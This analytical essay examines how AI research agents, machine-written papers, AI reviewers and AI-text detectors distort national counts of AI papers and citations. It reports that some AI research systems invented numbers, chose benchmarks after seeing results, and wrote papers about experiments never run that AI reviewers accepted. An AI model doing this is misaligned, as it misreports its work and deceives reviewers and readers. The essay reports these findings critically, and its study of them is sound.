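An AI research agent is a language model that can repeatedly run code, search the literature and act on what it finds, with little supervision. The company Sakana AI released an early example, the AI Scientist, in 2024. It proposes an idea, writes and runs the code for an experiment, analyses the results, drafts a manuscript and scores the draft with a simulated reviewer. Its successor tries several versions of an experiment and continues from the most promising ones.

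AI systems that write papers were cheap to run from the start. Shan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Academic Conferences are Potentially Facing Denominator Gaming*, cite an estimate of $15 per paper for the AI Scientist, and another system that used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to produce a paper in under 20 minutes for $2.33.

*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes a simpler procedure that uses much newer models. Two researchers at Purdue University gave groups of ordinary coding agents a short description of a field, access to papers and computing tools, and an instruction to keep making progress, but no scientific ideas. A fresh agent reviewed each result, and the agents then wrote it up and checked it by proof or computation where they could. Within weeks the agents produced research notes, paper-length drafts and formal proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science. The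 researchers estimate that they would need months to review it all.

### What tests of the papers found

The early systems did badly when outsiders checked their work, and *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) summarises several of these checks. In one, Beel and colleagues tested the AI Scientist on twelve proposed experiments, five of which failed because of coding errors. Four of the seven finished manuscripts contained wrong or invented numbers, so at most three of the twelve ideas led to a paper with reliable figures. The system also presented established techniques as new.

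Luo and colleagues audited two research systems and found flaws that barely showed in the finished papers, such as choosing a favourable benchmark after seeing the results. The auditor judged the papers correctly 53.7% of the time when it read only the manuscripts, and 81.5% of the time with the code and records of the work. Conference reviewers are usually closer to the manuscript-only case, because they have a few hours per paper and rarely rerun anything.

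Most of these tests used models that newer ones have since overtaken. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* rightly points out that a failure is evidence about one model on one date. The Purdue researchers found no major scientific error in the part of their agents' output they had checked, and a proof assistant (software that verifies every step of a proof) confirmed several results. But they were checking their own project and had not yet looked at most of the output.

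The most systematic comparison dates from October 2026. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Science or Slop?*, matched 390 AI-generated papers with human-written papers on the same research problem. Of the AI papers, 143 came from FARS, a system that runs the experiments and writes the manuscript itself, and 247 were submissions to Agents4Science 2025, a conference for AI-generated research. The team measured whether each paper held together, using six kinds of failure:

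- sections and figures that no other section refers to
- later sections that repeat earlier ones
- claims in the introduction with nothing leading up to them
- citations that the paper never compares or connects with other work
- diagrams cluttered with details that don't explain the method
- tables of results without a single concrete example

Together, the six measures identified the AI paper in 85.9% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Binoculars, a detector based on wording, identified it in 68.7%. The agents therefore resembled human authors more in their prose than in their reasoning.

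The comparison is a little biased against the AI papers, because a leading conference or journal had accepted every human paper, while most of the AI papers had passed no such test. Some of the gap must therefore come from selection. The same measures also distinguish rejected from accepted papers at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in every year starting in 2017, long before ChatGPT. They seem to detect weakly argued papers in general, including the many that agents wrote.

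The visible flaws in AI-written papers may disappear. When Oh and colleagues told a model to reduce them, the scores improved but the reasoning didn't, an example of Goodhart's law. A system that kept an edit only if the experiment records supported it closed 63% of the gap left by the best ordinary revision. Reviewers would find papers revised this way harder to spot, though some would also be good enough to accept.

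### Counting only conference papers

Conference review filters out some kinds of low-effort papers. Lin, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Stop DDoS Attacking the Research Community with AI-Generated Survey Papers*, collected 10,063 computer science papers posted on arXiv from 2020 to 2024 whose titles suggested they were surveys of existing work. The number posted each year rose throughout the period, and growth accelerated around 2022–2023. The number of authors who posted more than three surveys in a month with fewer than two collaborators also rose. More than five surveys of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to other software, appeared within about a month. A database that includes preprints counts each of them toward a country's total, whereas a selective conference would be unlikely to accept them all.

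The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) runs one of the leading conferences, and its 2026 meeting in Singapore, AAAI-26, is the best documented. It received 30,948 submissions, about twice the 15,532 of the year before, and accepted about 17.5% of main-track submissions (AAAI, 2026).

The denominator of the acceptance rate is less clear. The programme chairs, Jenkins and Taylor (2026), mention more than 30,000 abstracts but nearly 26,000 submitted papers in *We Survived! Program Chair Reflections from Running a Massive AAAI-26 Conference*. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, report that 22,977 main-track papers went to full review. If the rate is a percentage of those 22,977, AAAI accepted about 4,000 papers, which would be only 13% of the 30,948.

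AAAI also published a list headed "Authors per Country", with 18,453 for China and 3,051 for the United States. Adding Hong Kong, which is listed separately, brings China to 19,273. The fifteen entries total 28,728, far fewer than the roughly 70,000 people who submitted papers, so the list can't include every author. It may assign one country to each main-track submission, since the total is close to the 28,000 submissions that the organisers report elsewhere, or it could count only people whose papers were accepted.

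| | Share of AI papers with a known country, 2024 | Share of AAAI-26's list |
|---|---|---|
| China, without Hong Kong | 29.2% | 64.2% |
| United States | 12.0% | 10.6% |
| India | 12.4% | 1.9% |

The shares in the last column are slightly too high because the list omits smaller countries. Even so, India matches the United States in total AI papers but has less than a fifth of the American figure at AAAI. China's lead over the United States is much larger at AAAI than in the total, so restricting the count to AAAI does not shrink it, although this was the conference's first meeting in Asia, which may have attracted more Asian authors. If the list covers submissions, these differences arose before review.

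### Duplicate submissions

Some of the growth in submissions comes from authors who submit the same work more than once. In *AAAI-26 Dual Submissions* (2026), Wagstaff, Biswas and colleagues, all organisers of the conference, compared papers that shared at least one author, within AAAI-26 and between AAAI-26 and nine other conferences or review rounds. Software ranked pairs by similarity of title and abstract, a language model compared the full texts of the closest pairs, and three people read the worst cases.

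The conference organizers rejected 141 of the 22,423 papers under review (0.6%). They ran out of time to check further, and believe the true number of violations is "likely much, much higher", probably in the thousands. Exact copies were easy to find. The harder cases were pairs of papers that described one method under two names, sometimes with results identical to the last decimal place, or that gave slightly different solutions to one problem, each presented as the best with no mention of the other.

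Wagstaff and colleagues suspect, but haven't shown, that generative AI is behind much of this, since it can reword a paper in seconds. Submitting several reworded versions improves the odds of acceptance. If each version has a 17.5% chance and three go to different reviewers, the chance that at least one gets in is 1 − 0.825³, or about 44%. That assumes the three decisions are independent, which exaggerates the gain. If two versions get in, the authors' country receives two credits for one piece of research.

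### Denominator gaming

Shan and colleagues describe a way to exploit conferences without getting any bad papers accepted. They call it denominator gaming because it inflates the number of submissions, the denominator of the acceptance rate.

Suppose a conference receives 4 papers and accepts a quarter of them, so it takes 1. Someone now submits 8 worthless papers. If the organisers still want to accept a quarter, they must take 3 of the 12. Reviewers reject all the worthless ones, so the 3 places go to the original 4 papers, and their chance of acceptance rises from 25% to 75%. In general, if a conference has *N_h* genuine submissions, *N_a* worthless ones and a fixed acceptance rate α, the rate for genuine papers becomes

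α̂ = α × (1 + N_a / N_h)

The argument depends on conferences keeping their acceptance rates steady, and many do. From 2021 to 2025, the acceptance rate at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, averaged 25.5% with a standard deviation of about half a percentage point, while its submissions multiplied. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) accepted 6,552 of its 24,661 submissions in 2026, according to *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026). That is 26.6%, close to its recent average of 25.2%. AAAI's rate varies more, around an average of 20.6%. It fell somewhat below that average in the year AAAI's submissions doubled, but not nearly enough to hold the number of accepted papers constant.

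Nobody has shown that anyone has done this on purpose. Shan and colleagues tested once whether an agent could write a paper and submit it through the usual website, then withdrew the paper.

Submitting worthless papers to raise the acceptance rate of genuine ones also looks like a poor investment for an individual. At a conference with 30,000 genuine submissions, raising that rate from 25% to 30% would take 6,000 worthless papers. These would cost about $20,000, at $2.33 to write each one and just under a dollar to submit it. An author with ten genuine papers would gain half an acceptance on average, and a paper mill sells authorship places for far less. A country with 10,000 genuine papers would gain 500 acceptances at $40 each, but its share wouldn't change, because every other country's acceptances would rise in the same proportion.

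#### When a country's share does change

A country's share of publications grows only if reviewers accept some of its extra papers. Suppose a conference receives 10,000 papers, 4,000 of them from country A, and accepts 20%. If researchers in A then submit another 5,000 papers, written by agents, and the conference still accepts 20%, the number of accepted papers rises from 2,000 to 3,000.

| | Accepted from A | Accepted from elsewhere | A's share |
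|---|---|---|---|
| Before the extra papers | 800 | 1,200 | 40% |
| Reviewers reject all the extra papers | 1,200 | 1,800 | 40% |
| Reviewers accept them half as often as others | 1,560 | 1,440 | 52% |
| Reviewers can't tell them from others | 1,800 | 1,200 | 60% |

A country's share of accepted papers equals its share of submissions multiplied by its acceptance rate and divided by the conference's overall rate. If reviewers accept papers from every country at the same rate, the two shares are equal. If AAAI's list covers submissions, China would have about 64% of accepted papers at the average acceptance rate, and about 51% at four fifths of that rate.

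Shan and colleagues recommend that conferences commit to a range for the number of papers they accept, regardless of how many are submitted. This would prevent denominator gaming, but it wouldn't protect national shares. With 2,000 fixed places in the example, country A still gets 40%, 52% or 60% of them, and the other countries have fewer papers accepted.

A submission fee would do more to limit machine-written papers, because it makes each extra paper expensive. The International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence introduced one for 2026. A $100 fee would raise the cost of 6,000 papers from $20,000 to $620,000, but it would also deter researchers with little funding, which would lower poorer countries' publication counts for a reason unrelated to machine-written papers.

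### How much of the text AI writes

NeurIPS 2026 had a track for position papers, which argue for a point of view. The organisers let authors use AI for research and copy-editing but required them to write the text themselves. They then ran the submissions through a commercial detector made by Pangram. It divides a paper into passages, estimates the probability that each contains AI-generated text, and scores the paper by the share of passages it flags.

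NeurIPS (2026) rejected 178 submissions without review, 18.4% of the total, and asked for proof that another 123 had followed the rules. Of the 178, 77 had a score of at least 90%. Another 79 scored at least 80% and also had another warning sign, such as an author with several solo papers in the track. The remaining 22 scored at least 50%, and their authors had denied using AI or left the question blank.

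The organisers also compared the scores with those from the previous year and from a second track, which covers datasets and evaluation methods. They used papers accepted at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, as a control.

| | Papers scoring 50% or more | Papers scoring 90% or more |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS position papers, 2025 | 28.5% | 11.9% |
| NeurIPS position papers, 2026 | 70.5% | 42.7% |
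| NeurIPS dataset papers, 2025 | 5.6% | 0.8% |
| NeurIPS dataset papers, 2026 | 43.7% | 9.3% |
| FAccT accepted papers, 2022 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| FAccT accepted papers, 2025 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

These scores are based on passages of 250 to 350 words, and a single AI-written paragraph can cause a whole passage to be classed as AI-written. With passages of about 100 words, which the organisers used for their decisions, the share of 2026 position papers scoring 90% or more drops from 42.7% to 12.7%. Both methods still detect AI text in most of the papers.

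The dataset papers are closer to ordinary AI research than the position papers are, so their rise from 5.6% to 43.7% in one year matters more for national counts. Those percentages cover submissions, though, and there is less evidence about what reviewers accept. Pangram found that 9% of the papers submitted to ICLR 2026 were more than half AI text and that several hundred were entirely AI-generated, which is perhaps 1% to 4% of some 19,500 submissions. NeurIPS quotes a figure of 1% for the papers ICLR accepted. If the two figures use the same definition, review removed some of the AI-generated papers, but probably not many.

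Oh and colleagues found a clearer pattern in ICLR's review scores. Papers with the lowest rating, 2, averaged 26% "AI-likeness", compared with 12% for papers rated 9. Reviewers mark down the sort of paper that agents tend to write, but by this measure many such papers would still be accepted.

### How often detectors are wrong

Detectors are now good at recognising text written entirely by humans or entirely by machines. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, tested five of them on about 50,000 peer reviews. Pangram, a commercial detector, caught 98.3% of the fully AI-generated reviews and wrongly flagged none of the human ones. GPTZero, also commercial, caught 95.8% and wrongly flagged 1%. The best free detector caught only 70%.

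AI-text detectors are less accurate on reviews that people wrote and then polished with a model, a practice most conferences allow. Pangram labelled 3.1% of these reviews as AI-generated, and GPTZero labelled 3.4%. If a conference used a detector to judge 75,000 polished reviews individually, a 3% error rate would mean about 2,250 false accusations.

Judging a whole paper is safer than judging a single passage, because a paper contains many passages. If a polished paper has 20 passages and the detector has an independent 3.1% chance of wrongly flagging each one, the chance that it flags at least half is about one in ten billion. The real risk must be higher, because the detector will repeatedly flag an author whose style resembles a model's. Saha and colleagues point out that they can't tell from their data how much higher.

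Missing AI-written text is probably the more common error. NeurIPS tested ten position papers written entirely by ChatGPT. With 100-word passages, only seven scored 90% or more, so the other three would have escaped outright rejection on the score alone. Authors can also use software that rewrites AI text to sound human. Shan and colleagues cite a method that cuts detection by more than 98%, but Saha and colleagues found that Pangram still detected AI involvement in 92.8% of the reviews they disguised.

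Even a perfect detector of machine-written text would miss the main problem for national counts, which is that an agent can design a study, run it and analyse the data before a person writes the paper from the agent's notes. The NeurIPS rules concern writing, so they allow such a paper but would exclude a careful human study with machine-written text.

### AI as a reviewer

Reviewing has also become cheaper, which helps conferences. AAAI (2025) had planned three reviewers for every paper in the first round, but papers instead received at least two human reviews and one from an AI system built on OpenAI's GPT-5. The system examined each paper in stages, including its evaluation, correctness and significance, and could run code and search the literature. It gave no scores and did not replace any human reviewer. It reviewed all 22,977 papers in less than a day, for under a dollar each.

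Biswas and colleagues received 5,834 survey responses from authors and committee members. On a scale from −2 to 2, respondents rated the AI reviews 0.67 points higher than human reviews at identifying technical errors. About 54% found them useful and 20% didn't. But 49% of the committee members said the AI had missed something a human would probably have caught, and only 14% said it had changed their view of the paper. People chose whether to answer, so those with strong opinions may be overrepresented.

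Many reviewers use AI without being asked. Pangram classified 21% of the reviews at ICLR 2026 (15,899) as fully AI-generated. Saha and colleagues think this is too high because detectors misclassify reviews written partly by a person as fully AI-generated. Judging by the error rates Saha and colleagues report, human-written reviews that were polished with AI and wrongly flagged would account for only about one of the 21 percentage points. Reviews that a person sketched and a model expanded could account for more.

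AI reviewers are easier to fool than the AAAI survey suggests. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which agents wrote papers about experiments they had never run, and AI reviewers accepted up to 82% of the papers. Some reviewers recommended accepting a paper even after raising doubts about its integrity.

Liu and colleagues also model how authors and reviewers influence each other. Authors either write whatever is likely to be accepted or explore riskier questions, and reviewers either check papers carefully or judge them superficially. Writing for acceptance benefits authors more than exploring when α + βy > 0, where *y* is the share of superficial reviews. Superficial reviewing benefits reviewers more than careful checking when γ + κx > 0, where *x* is the share of authors writing for acceptance.

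With the illustrative values α = −2, β = 5, γ = −1 and κ = 2, the thresholds are 40% of reviews being superficial and 50% of authors writing for acceptance. Under the same rules, a field that starts below both moves towards careful reviewing and exploratory work, and one that starts above both moves towards superficial reviewing and writing for acceptance. If agents make writing for acceptance easier, so that α rises to −1, the first threshold drops to 20%, and a field where 30% of reviews are superficial is now above it. Such a field could keep accepting as many papers as before, so a national count wouldn't show the change.

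### When the machine-produced papers are good

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematical problems in geometry, computer science, algebra and other fields. The company withdrew three of them for errors within 24 hours (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). Its mathematical advisers called the release "the beginning, not the completion" (Constantin, *OpenAI maths release*, 2026).

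OpenAI's 722 papers are machine-produced, but they are also strong evidence of national ability because an American company built the model that wrote them. A paper count measures that ability poorly. The papers are in a repository on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so a bibliographic database may not include them unless someone posts them elsewhere. If it did, most would count as mathematics rather than AI. Even if all of them counted as AI papers, they would add less than 4% to the roughly 18,800 that Stanford HAI's figures imply for the United States in 2024. The number of manuscripts is also a poor guide to the achievement because there are nearly two for every problem.

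Publication counts can undervalue a single result even more. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes how about ten thousand OpenAI agents worked for 88 hours in September 2026 on the Navier–Stokes equations, which model fluid flow. The agents proved that the equations can break down in finite time when a smooth outside force drives the fluid, and a computer checked the proof in another 17 hours. The work produced one 166-page report, which gets one credit in a whole count, the same as the fifth survey of the Model Context Protocol.

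Citations might eventually show a difference between these two papers, but a count of accepted papers doesn't, and each would take one place at a conference with room for 4,000.

### Which country gets the credit

If a team in Brazil gives a topic to an American company's agent and publishes the ten papers it writes, databases credit all ten to Brazil and none to the United States, because they assign papers by author affiliation. Leading journals don't accept a model as an author because, as Lin and colleagues explain, it can't take responsibility for the work. That rule makes sense for accountability, but it leaves the country that built the model out of the record.

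There is a reasonable case for continuing to credit papers to the researcher's country when an agent helps produce them. Brazil has always received full credit for the work of a biologist there who uses a German microscope. A researcher who knows which question to ask, and can tell a good answer from a bad one, also contributes something real when using an agent.

The comparison with a microscope gets weaker as the agent does more. A microscope doesn't choose the experiment or write the paper, and the Purdue researchers supplied no ideas. It also matters whether the country could keep producing papers without its AI supplier. Suppose researchers in a country publish 1,000 papers a year and foreign agents write 400 of them. If the foreign companies cut off access, the country would be left with 600. The figure of 1,000 is right as a measure of how much AI the country's researchers use, but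 two thirds too high as a measure of what the country can do by itself.

It is hard to establish how often researchers rely on models from another country. Text detectors estimate whether a model wrote a passage but don't identify which country the model came from, so the high rates of AI-assisted writing in South Korea and China don't show how many authors there used American models. The clearest documented case is in reviewing, where AAAI used an American model to assess papers that came mostly from China, if AAAI's country list covers submissions.

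The NeurIPS position track already required authors to state how they had used AI tools. If conferences also asked authors which model they had used and published the answers, analysts could count how many of each country's accepted papers depended on a foreign model. The count would rely on authors answering honestly, and 22 of the position papers that NeurIPS rejected came from people who had denied using AI or hadn't answered.

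## Whether citation counts correct for inflated output

Counting citations instead of papers removes much of the padding from a country's total, but not all of it. A worthless paper should attract no citations, but its reference list still adds citations to other papers. Researchers in every major country cite their compatriots more often than the country's size would predict, so a country that publishes many weak papers also gives its own research many extra citations.

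### Citations in the AI Index

Chinese papers received 20.6% of all AI citations in 2024, European papers 19.5% and American papers 12.6%, according to Stanford HAI. China published about 2.4 times as many AI papers as the United States but received only about 1.6 times as many citations. Europe published 38% fewer papers than China and received almost as many citations. Counting citations instead of papers therefore narrows China's lead, as it should if some of China's papers are padding. Chinese papers could also receive fewer citations each because foreign researchers overlook them.

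Stanford HAI also lists the 100 most-cited AI papers from each year, and there the United States still leads.

| Papers in the top 100 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 64 | 58 | 50 | 46 |
| China | 33 | 34 | 34 | 41 |

The gap between the United States and China has shrunk from 31 papers to five, as the American count fell by 18 and China's rose by eight. Some of the American decline may reflect secrecy. Papers from industry fell from 17 in 2021 to six in 2024. Those figures apparently exclude joint work with universities, since Google alone had seven papers on the 2024 list.

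The five-paper lead is also uncertain. Stanford HAI warns that the list can change as citations accumulate. The list uses whole counting, so the ten places charted for 2024 have 155 credits in total. Hong Kong is listed separately with 15 papers, some of which probably have mainland co-authors. Together, mainland China and Hong Kong have between 41 and 56 papers, so they could already be ahead of the United States.

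India gains least from this measure. It published slightly more AI papers than the United States in 2024, but it had only four in the top 100.

### Measuring home bias

Home bias is the extent to which a country's researchers cite each other more than the country's size would predict. Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay (2025), in *Paper tiger*, measured it for 3.75 million articles published in 461 leading journals between 2000 and 2021. They traced 202 million citations to those articles from all Web of Science journals, and used fractional counting to assign the articles and citations to countries.

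Large countries naturally cite themselves a lot, because they have more researchers to do the citing. If nationality made no difference, a country that wrote 15% of the world's papers would supply about 15% of the citations to anyone's work, including its own. Qiu and colleagues therefore subtract that expected share:

home bias = (home citations / all citations the country receives) − (the country's papers / the world's papers)

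China received 57.2% of its citations from Chinese papers, and its home bias was 42.3 percentage points. The table gives the share of the world's papers that these figures imply.

| | Citations from home | Share of world's papers | Home bias, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 57.2% | 14.9% | 42.3 |
| India | 26.8% | 3.6% | 23.2 |
| Iran | 24.8% | 1.6% | 23.2 |
| United States | 37.1% | 21.2% | 15.9 |

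To adjust a country's total, Qiu and colleagues keep all its foreign citations and cut its home citations to the expected number, which is the same as multiplying the total by one minus the home bias. This lowers China's total from 16.9 million citations to about 9.8 million, and America's from 81 million to about 68 million. China falls from second place to fourth in total citations, behind the United Kingdom and Germany, and from 14th to 20th in citations per paper.

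The excess home citations seem to be worth less than others. In countries with a strong home bias, home citations are less likely than foreign ones to come from papers on a related topic. Distance and language don't explain China's figure. Qiu and colleagues also calculated home bias in trade, and China's was among the lowest. They conclude that something in China's research environment is responsible. They mention powerful colleagues' influence over promotions and grants as a possible cause, but don't test it.

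### Whether the adjustment is fair to China

China's fall to fourth place depends on a benchmark that probably overstates its home bias. A paper can only be cited by later papers, and most Chinese papers in the sample came late in the period, when China produced a much larger share of the world's research. The 14.9% average therefore understates China's share of the papers that could have cited them. When Qiu and colleagues compared countries separately by field and within four shorter periods, China's home bias was about 30 points. Applying that figure to the total would leave China with 11.8 million citations. Germany had 12.2 million before its own adjustment, so it would be unclear which country ranked higher.

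Foreign researchers may also cite Chinese work too little. In a separate study of chemistry, the same three economists found that American researchers cited Chinese papers 28% less than comparable work from elsewhere. Such neglect raises the measured home bias even if Chinese researchers don't cite each other too much.

Suppose that all foreign researchers neglected Chinese work to the same degree as American chemists. Of every 100 citations Chinese papers now receive, 42.8 come from abroad. Without the neglect, those foreign citations would rise to 59.4. The home share would fall from 57.2% to 49%, and the home bias from 42 points to 34, so foreign neglect would explain about a fifth of the bias. With the missing citations restored, China's adjusted total would be about 13 million, above Germany's. Extending a result about American chemists to the whole world is a generous assumption. But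 a modest correction is enough to change China's rank, while none of these corrections brings it close to the United States.

The results apply only loosely to AI. The data end in 2021, before ChatGPT, and exclude the conferences where AI researchers publish much of their best work. Computer science is only one of the 20 fields covered. China's home bias is the largest of any country in every field except space science and pharmacology, so it is probably large in computer science journals too. China's home bias was also growing, from 28.5 points for papers published in 2000.

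### How weak papers create citations

Home bias, the tendency to cite research from one's own country, matters more when papers are easy to produce, because every new paper adds a reference list. Suppose countries A and B each publish 100 papers with 30 references per paper, and 60% of each country's references are to its own research and the rest to the other's. Each country receives 3,000 citations. Researchers in A then publish another 100 papers, which nobody cites. Those papers contain 3,000 references, 1,800 to work from A and 1,200 to work from B. Country A now has 4,800 of the 9,000 citations, and its share has risen from 50% to 53.3%. Without home bias, its share would have stayed at 50%.

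In general, if reference lists are equally long everywhere, a country's share of citations is

c = p × h + (1 − p) × f

where *p* is its share of the world's papers, *h* is the fraction of its authors' references that go to home research, and *f* is the fraction of other countries' references that go to its research. If its share of papers rises by Δp and nobody cites the extra papers, its share of citations rises by Δp × (h − f).

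The figures from Qiu and colleagues imply that *h* is about 32% for China and *f* about 4%. (The 32% is a share of the references Chinese authors give, whereas the 57.2% above is a share of the citations Chinese papers receive.) Each extra percentage point in China's share of papers would add about 0.28 points to its share of citations. On the earlier estimate, unequal gains from AI writing tools could raise China's share of AI papers from 29.2% to 32.3%. Its citation share would rise by only about 0.9 points, so counting citations would remove nearly three quarters of the inflation. The remaining inflation could be larger in AI, where Chinese researchers have more Chinese work to cite.

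Longer reference lists would add to the effect, but the evidence that AI use lengthens them is mixed. Feng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation*, found that AI-assisted papers in health informatics had longer lists than other recent papers. Cokyasar (2026), in *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants*, compared 1.8 million engineering articles with the trend before 2023. Words typical of language-model output appeared 82% more often than the trend predicted, but the length of reference lists and the number of articles both stayed within 4% of it. However, Cokyasar studied only leading journals up to 2025, and a surge of weak papers would be more likely to appear elsewhere.

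### Fake papers that supply citations

Some papers seem to exist only for their reference lists. Elle O'Brien, a data scientist at the University of Michigan, was checking who had cited her work when she found a reworded copy of a preprint she had written with Grischa Liebel and Sebastian Baltes. The Scientist's *Fake Authors, Real Citations* reports that the copy's six authors didn't exist, although three were listed at the real authors' universities. The text read as if someone had asked a chatbot to rephrase the original, and many of the references were unrelated to the subject.

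The three researchers then looked at who benefited. One conference paper had 91 citations, of which only four came from papers published by the two main computing societies. Most of the others came from preprint servers. Liebel found 15 fake papers citing it on the preprint server SSRN, which has since removed them all. The citation database had also made mistakes, since some of the arXiv papers it listed as citing the paper didn't mention it.

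That paper's author denies any involvement and says he reported the fakes himself. A second researcher who gained citations also denies involvement. Liebel and Baltes point out that someone could use the same method to discredit a colleague, so the citations alone don't show who was responsible.

Fifteen fake papers with 30 references each provide 450 citations. Divided among 30 real papers, that is 15 extra citations each, which could be enough to lift some of them into the top 10% of their field and year. The same 450 citations would hardly register in a national total of several million. A network this small is inexpensive to run, and a language model makes the copies hard to catch with text-matching software.

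Citations from fake preprints could enter the AI Index through OpenAlex, but the Web of Science, which ASPI uses, should exclude most of them.

### References to papers that don't exist

Language models also invent references. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from arXiv, bioRxiv, SSRN and PubMed Central, a biomedical archive. They searched for each title in two large databases and then in Google Scholar. Some genuine references always fail to match because of formatting errors or obscure sources, so they took the failure rate from before language models as a baseline and counted only the excess as invented.

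Authors cited an estimated 146,932 invented references in 2025. The estimate uses data through August and assumes that the trend continued to December. By August, invented references made up 0.39% of all references on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN. Most of the affected papers contained only a few invented references among many real ones. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports an analysis of biomedical papers in which the share with invented references rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in 2026.

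Invented references have little direct effect on national citation counts, because a database can't credit a country with a citation to a nonexistent paper unless it wrongly matches the reference to a real paper. Many of the names in these references are also invented, but when a name matches a real scientist, that scientist has on average 68.8% more publications and 58.3% more citations than the scientists named in comparable real references.

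The real references in the same papers also favour prominent authors. Unlike the fake ones, they add to citation counts, and there are far more of them. If language models lead authors to cite researchers who are already famous, the countries with the most established scientists should gain citations. That would probably help the United States more than a newer scientific power, but Zhao and colleagues don't break their results down by country.

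Peer review catches few invented references. In a set of bioRxiv preprints, 85.3% of them were still there after a journal had published the paper.

### Whether AI-assisted papers attract more citations

If AI-assisted writing attracted more citations, countries whose researchers use it heavily would rise in citation counts even if their research were no better. In *LLM Signals in Funded Grants*, Naser (2026) cites his study with McCreery of 1.17 million engineering papers, which found that AI-assisted writing was associated with more citations. *Smaller, Younger, and More Visible* (2026) also links signs of AI use to greater visibility soon after publication.

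Other studies disagree. Feng and colleagues examined 69,209 health informatics papers and found no consistent citation advantage or disadvantage over fixed periods after publication. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) found a small decline. Among 2023 papers containing words that chatbots favour, 11.16% reached the top 10% by citations, compared with between 13.58% and 14.42% of papers with the same words from 2016 to 2022. People who used those words before chatbots evidently wrote better-than-average papers, and AI-assisted authors then joined them. If AI-assisted authors wrote half of the 2023 group and the other half did as well as before, about 8% of the AI-assisted papers would have reached the top 10%.

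None of these studies can separate the effect of AI tools from existing differences between researchers who use them and those who don't. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *Earlier citation practices are linked to signs of artificial intelligence use*, found that authors who showed fewer signs of AI use than expected also cited older work and reused sources more often, and that they already did so before 2023. Researchers who took up the tools may also have already differed from others in how many citations they received.

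*Who Gets Seen in the Age of AI* (Khan, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on regional differences, based on about 238,000 computer science articles. Authors in the "Global East", mostly Asia, changed their writing more after ChatGPT appeared, but Western authors gained more citations for a given amount of change. The visibility of Eastern countries rose modestly, and researchers cited work from their own region slightly more than before. The change in writing was small, about 7% of the normal variation between articles, so the analysis can't support precise estimates of who gained.

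Even if AI-assisted papers do attract more citations, the effect on national shares would be limited. In 2025, 82% of China's biomedical papers and 28% of the United Kingdom's showed signs of AI help. At those shares, a 10% citation advantage for AI-assisted papers would raise China's citations by 8.2% and the United Kingdom's by 2.8%, a gain of about 5% for China relative to the United Kingdom.

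### How each measure responds to a flood of weak papers

Suppose countries A and B each publish 50,000 AI papers in a year. In A's papers, 60% of references are to research from A, compared with 30% in B's papers. A has 4,000 of the 10,000 most-cited papers, 1,000 of the next 2,000, and 35 of the top 100. Researchers in A then publish another 20,000 papers that nobody cites.

| Measure | A's share before | A's share after |
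|---|---|---|
| Papers | 50.0% | 58.3% |
| All citations | 45.0% | 47.5% |
| Top 10% of papers | 40.0% | 41.7% |
| Top 100 papers | 35.0% | 35.0% |

The raw citation total rises because the new papers' reference lists add citations. The top-10% share rises because half of the 2,000 papers that newly qualify are from A. The 41.7% is a minimum, since the new papers also cite work from A and would push some of that work over the cut-off. The top-100 list has a fixed length, so uncited papers can't enlarge it, and a paper near the top usually has far more citations than a small network of fakes could provide.

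If the extra papers are mediocre rather than worthless, and some of them are cited, A's share of the top 10% rises further. Suppose 5% of A's 20,000 new papers were good enough to enter the top 10%, and these 1,000 papers displaced equal numbers from each country. A would then have about 5,500 of the 12,000 high-impact papers, or 45.8%.

A top-100 list has different problems. *Citing Less Critically* (2026) cites earlier research which found that the references language models recommend resemble human choices but favor already influential papers more strongly. As more authors use these suggestions, a paper with an early lead may pull further ahead, whatever its merit. The list is also so short that chance matters a great deal. India's four papers in 2024 could easily have been two or seven, depending on the success of a few research groups.

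## How closely paper counts track the ability to build advanced AI

European researchers published about 50% more AI papers than American researchers in 2024, but in 2025 Europe produced two notable AI models and the United States produced 50. This mismatch would exist even without purchased or chatbot-written papers, because companies build nearly all the leading models and universities write most of the papers.

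### How Epoch AI chooses notable models

Any comparison of papers with models needs a list of models, and the usual one is Epoch AI's hand-curated database. Epoch AI's *Inclusion* sets out the rules. A model is notable if it meets any one of these conditions:

- more than 5,000 citations
- a training cost above $1 million in 2023 dollars, or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater
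- more than a million monthly users
- the best performance to date on a task of real interest, usually shown on a recognised benchmark
- comparable historical importance
- a judgement by Epoch's staff that it is as notable as the models that meet the other conditions

By this standard, 1,128 of the 3,731 models (about 30%) in Epoch AI's *Records* are notable. Epoch's staff find candidates by following the news, company releases and benchmark results. They usually add the most prominent models within days, but lesser-known ones can take months. Stanford HAI's counts for 2025 come from a copy of the database made on 12 February 2026, so they may miss some models from late in the year, probably from less famous developers.

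Compiling the list requires judgement at several points, so two careful people applying these rules would disagree about some models. This hardly matters when one country has 50 models, but it could easily decide which country comes third. The cost condition also gets stricter over time. If the most expensive model so far cost $500 million to train, a new one needs to cost at least $5 million to qualify on cost alone, and a $3 million model that would once have qualified no longer does.

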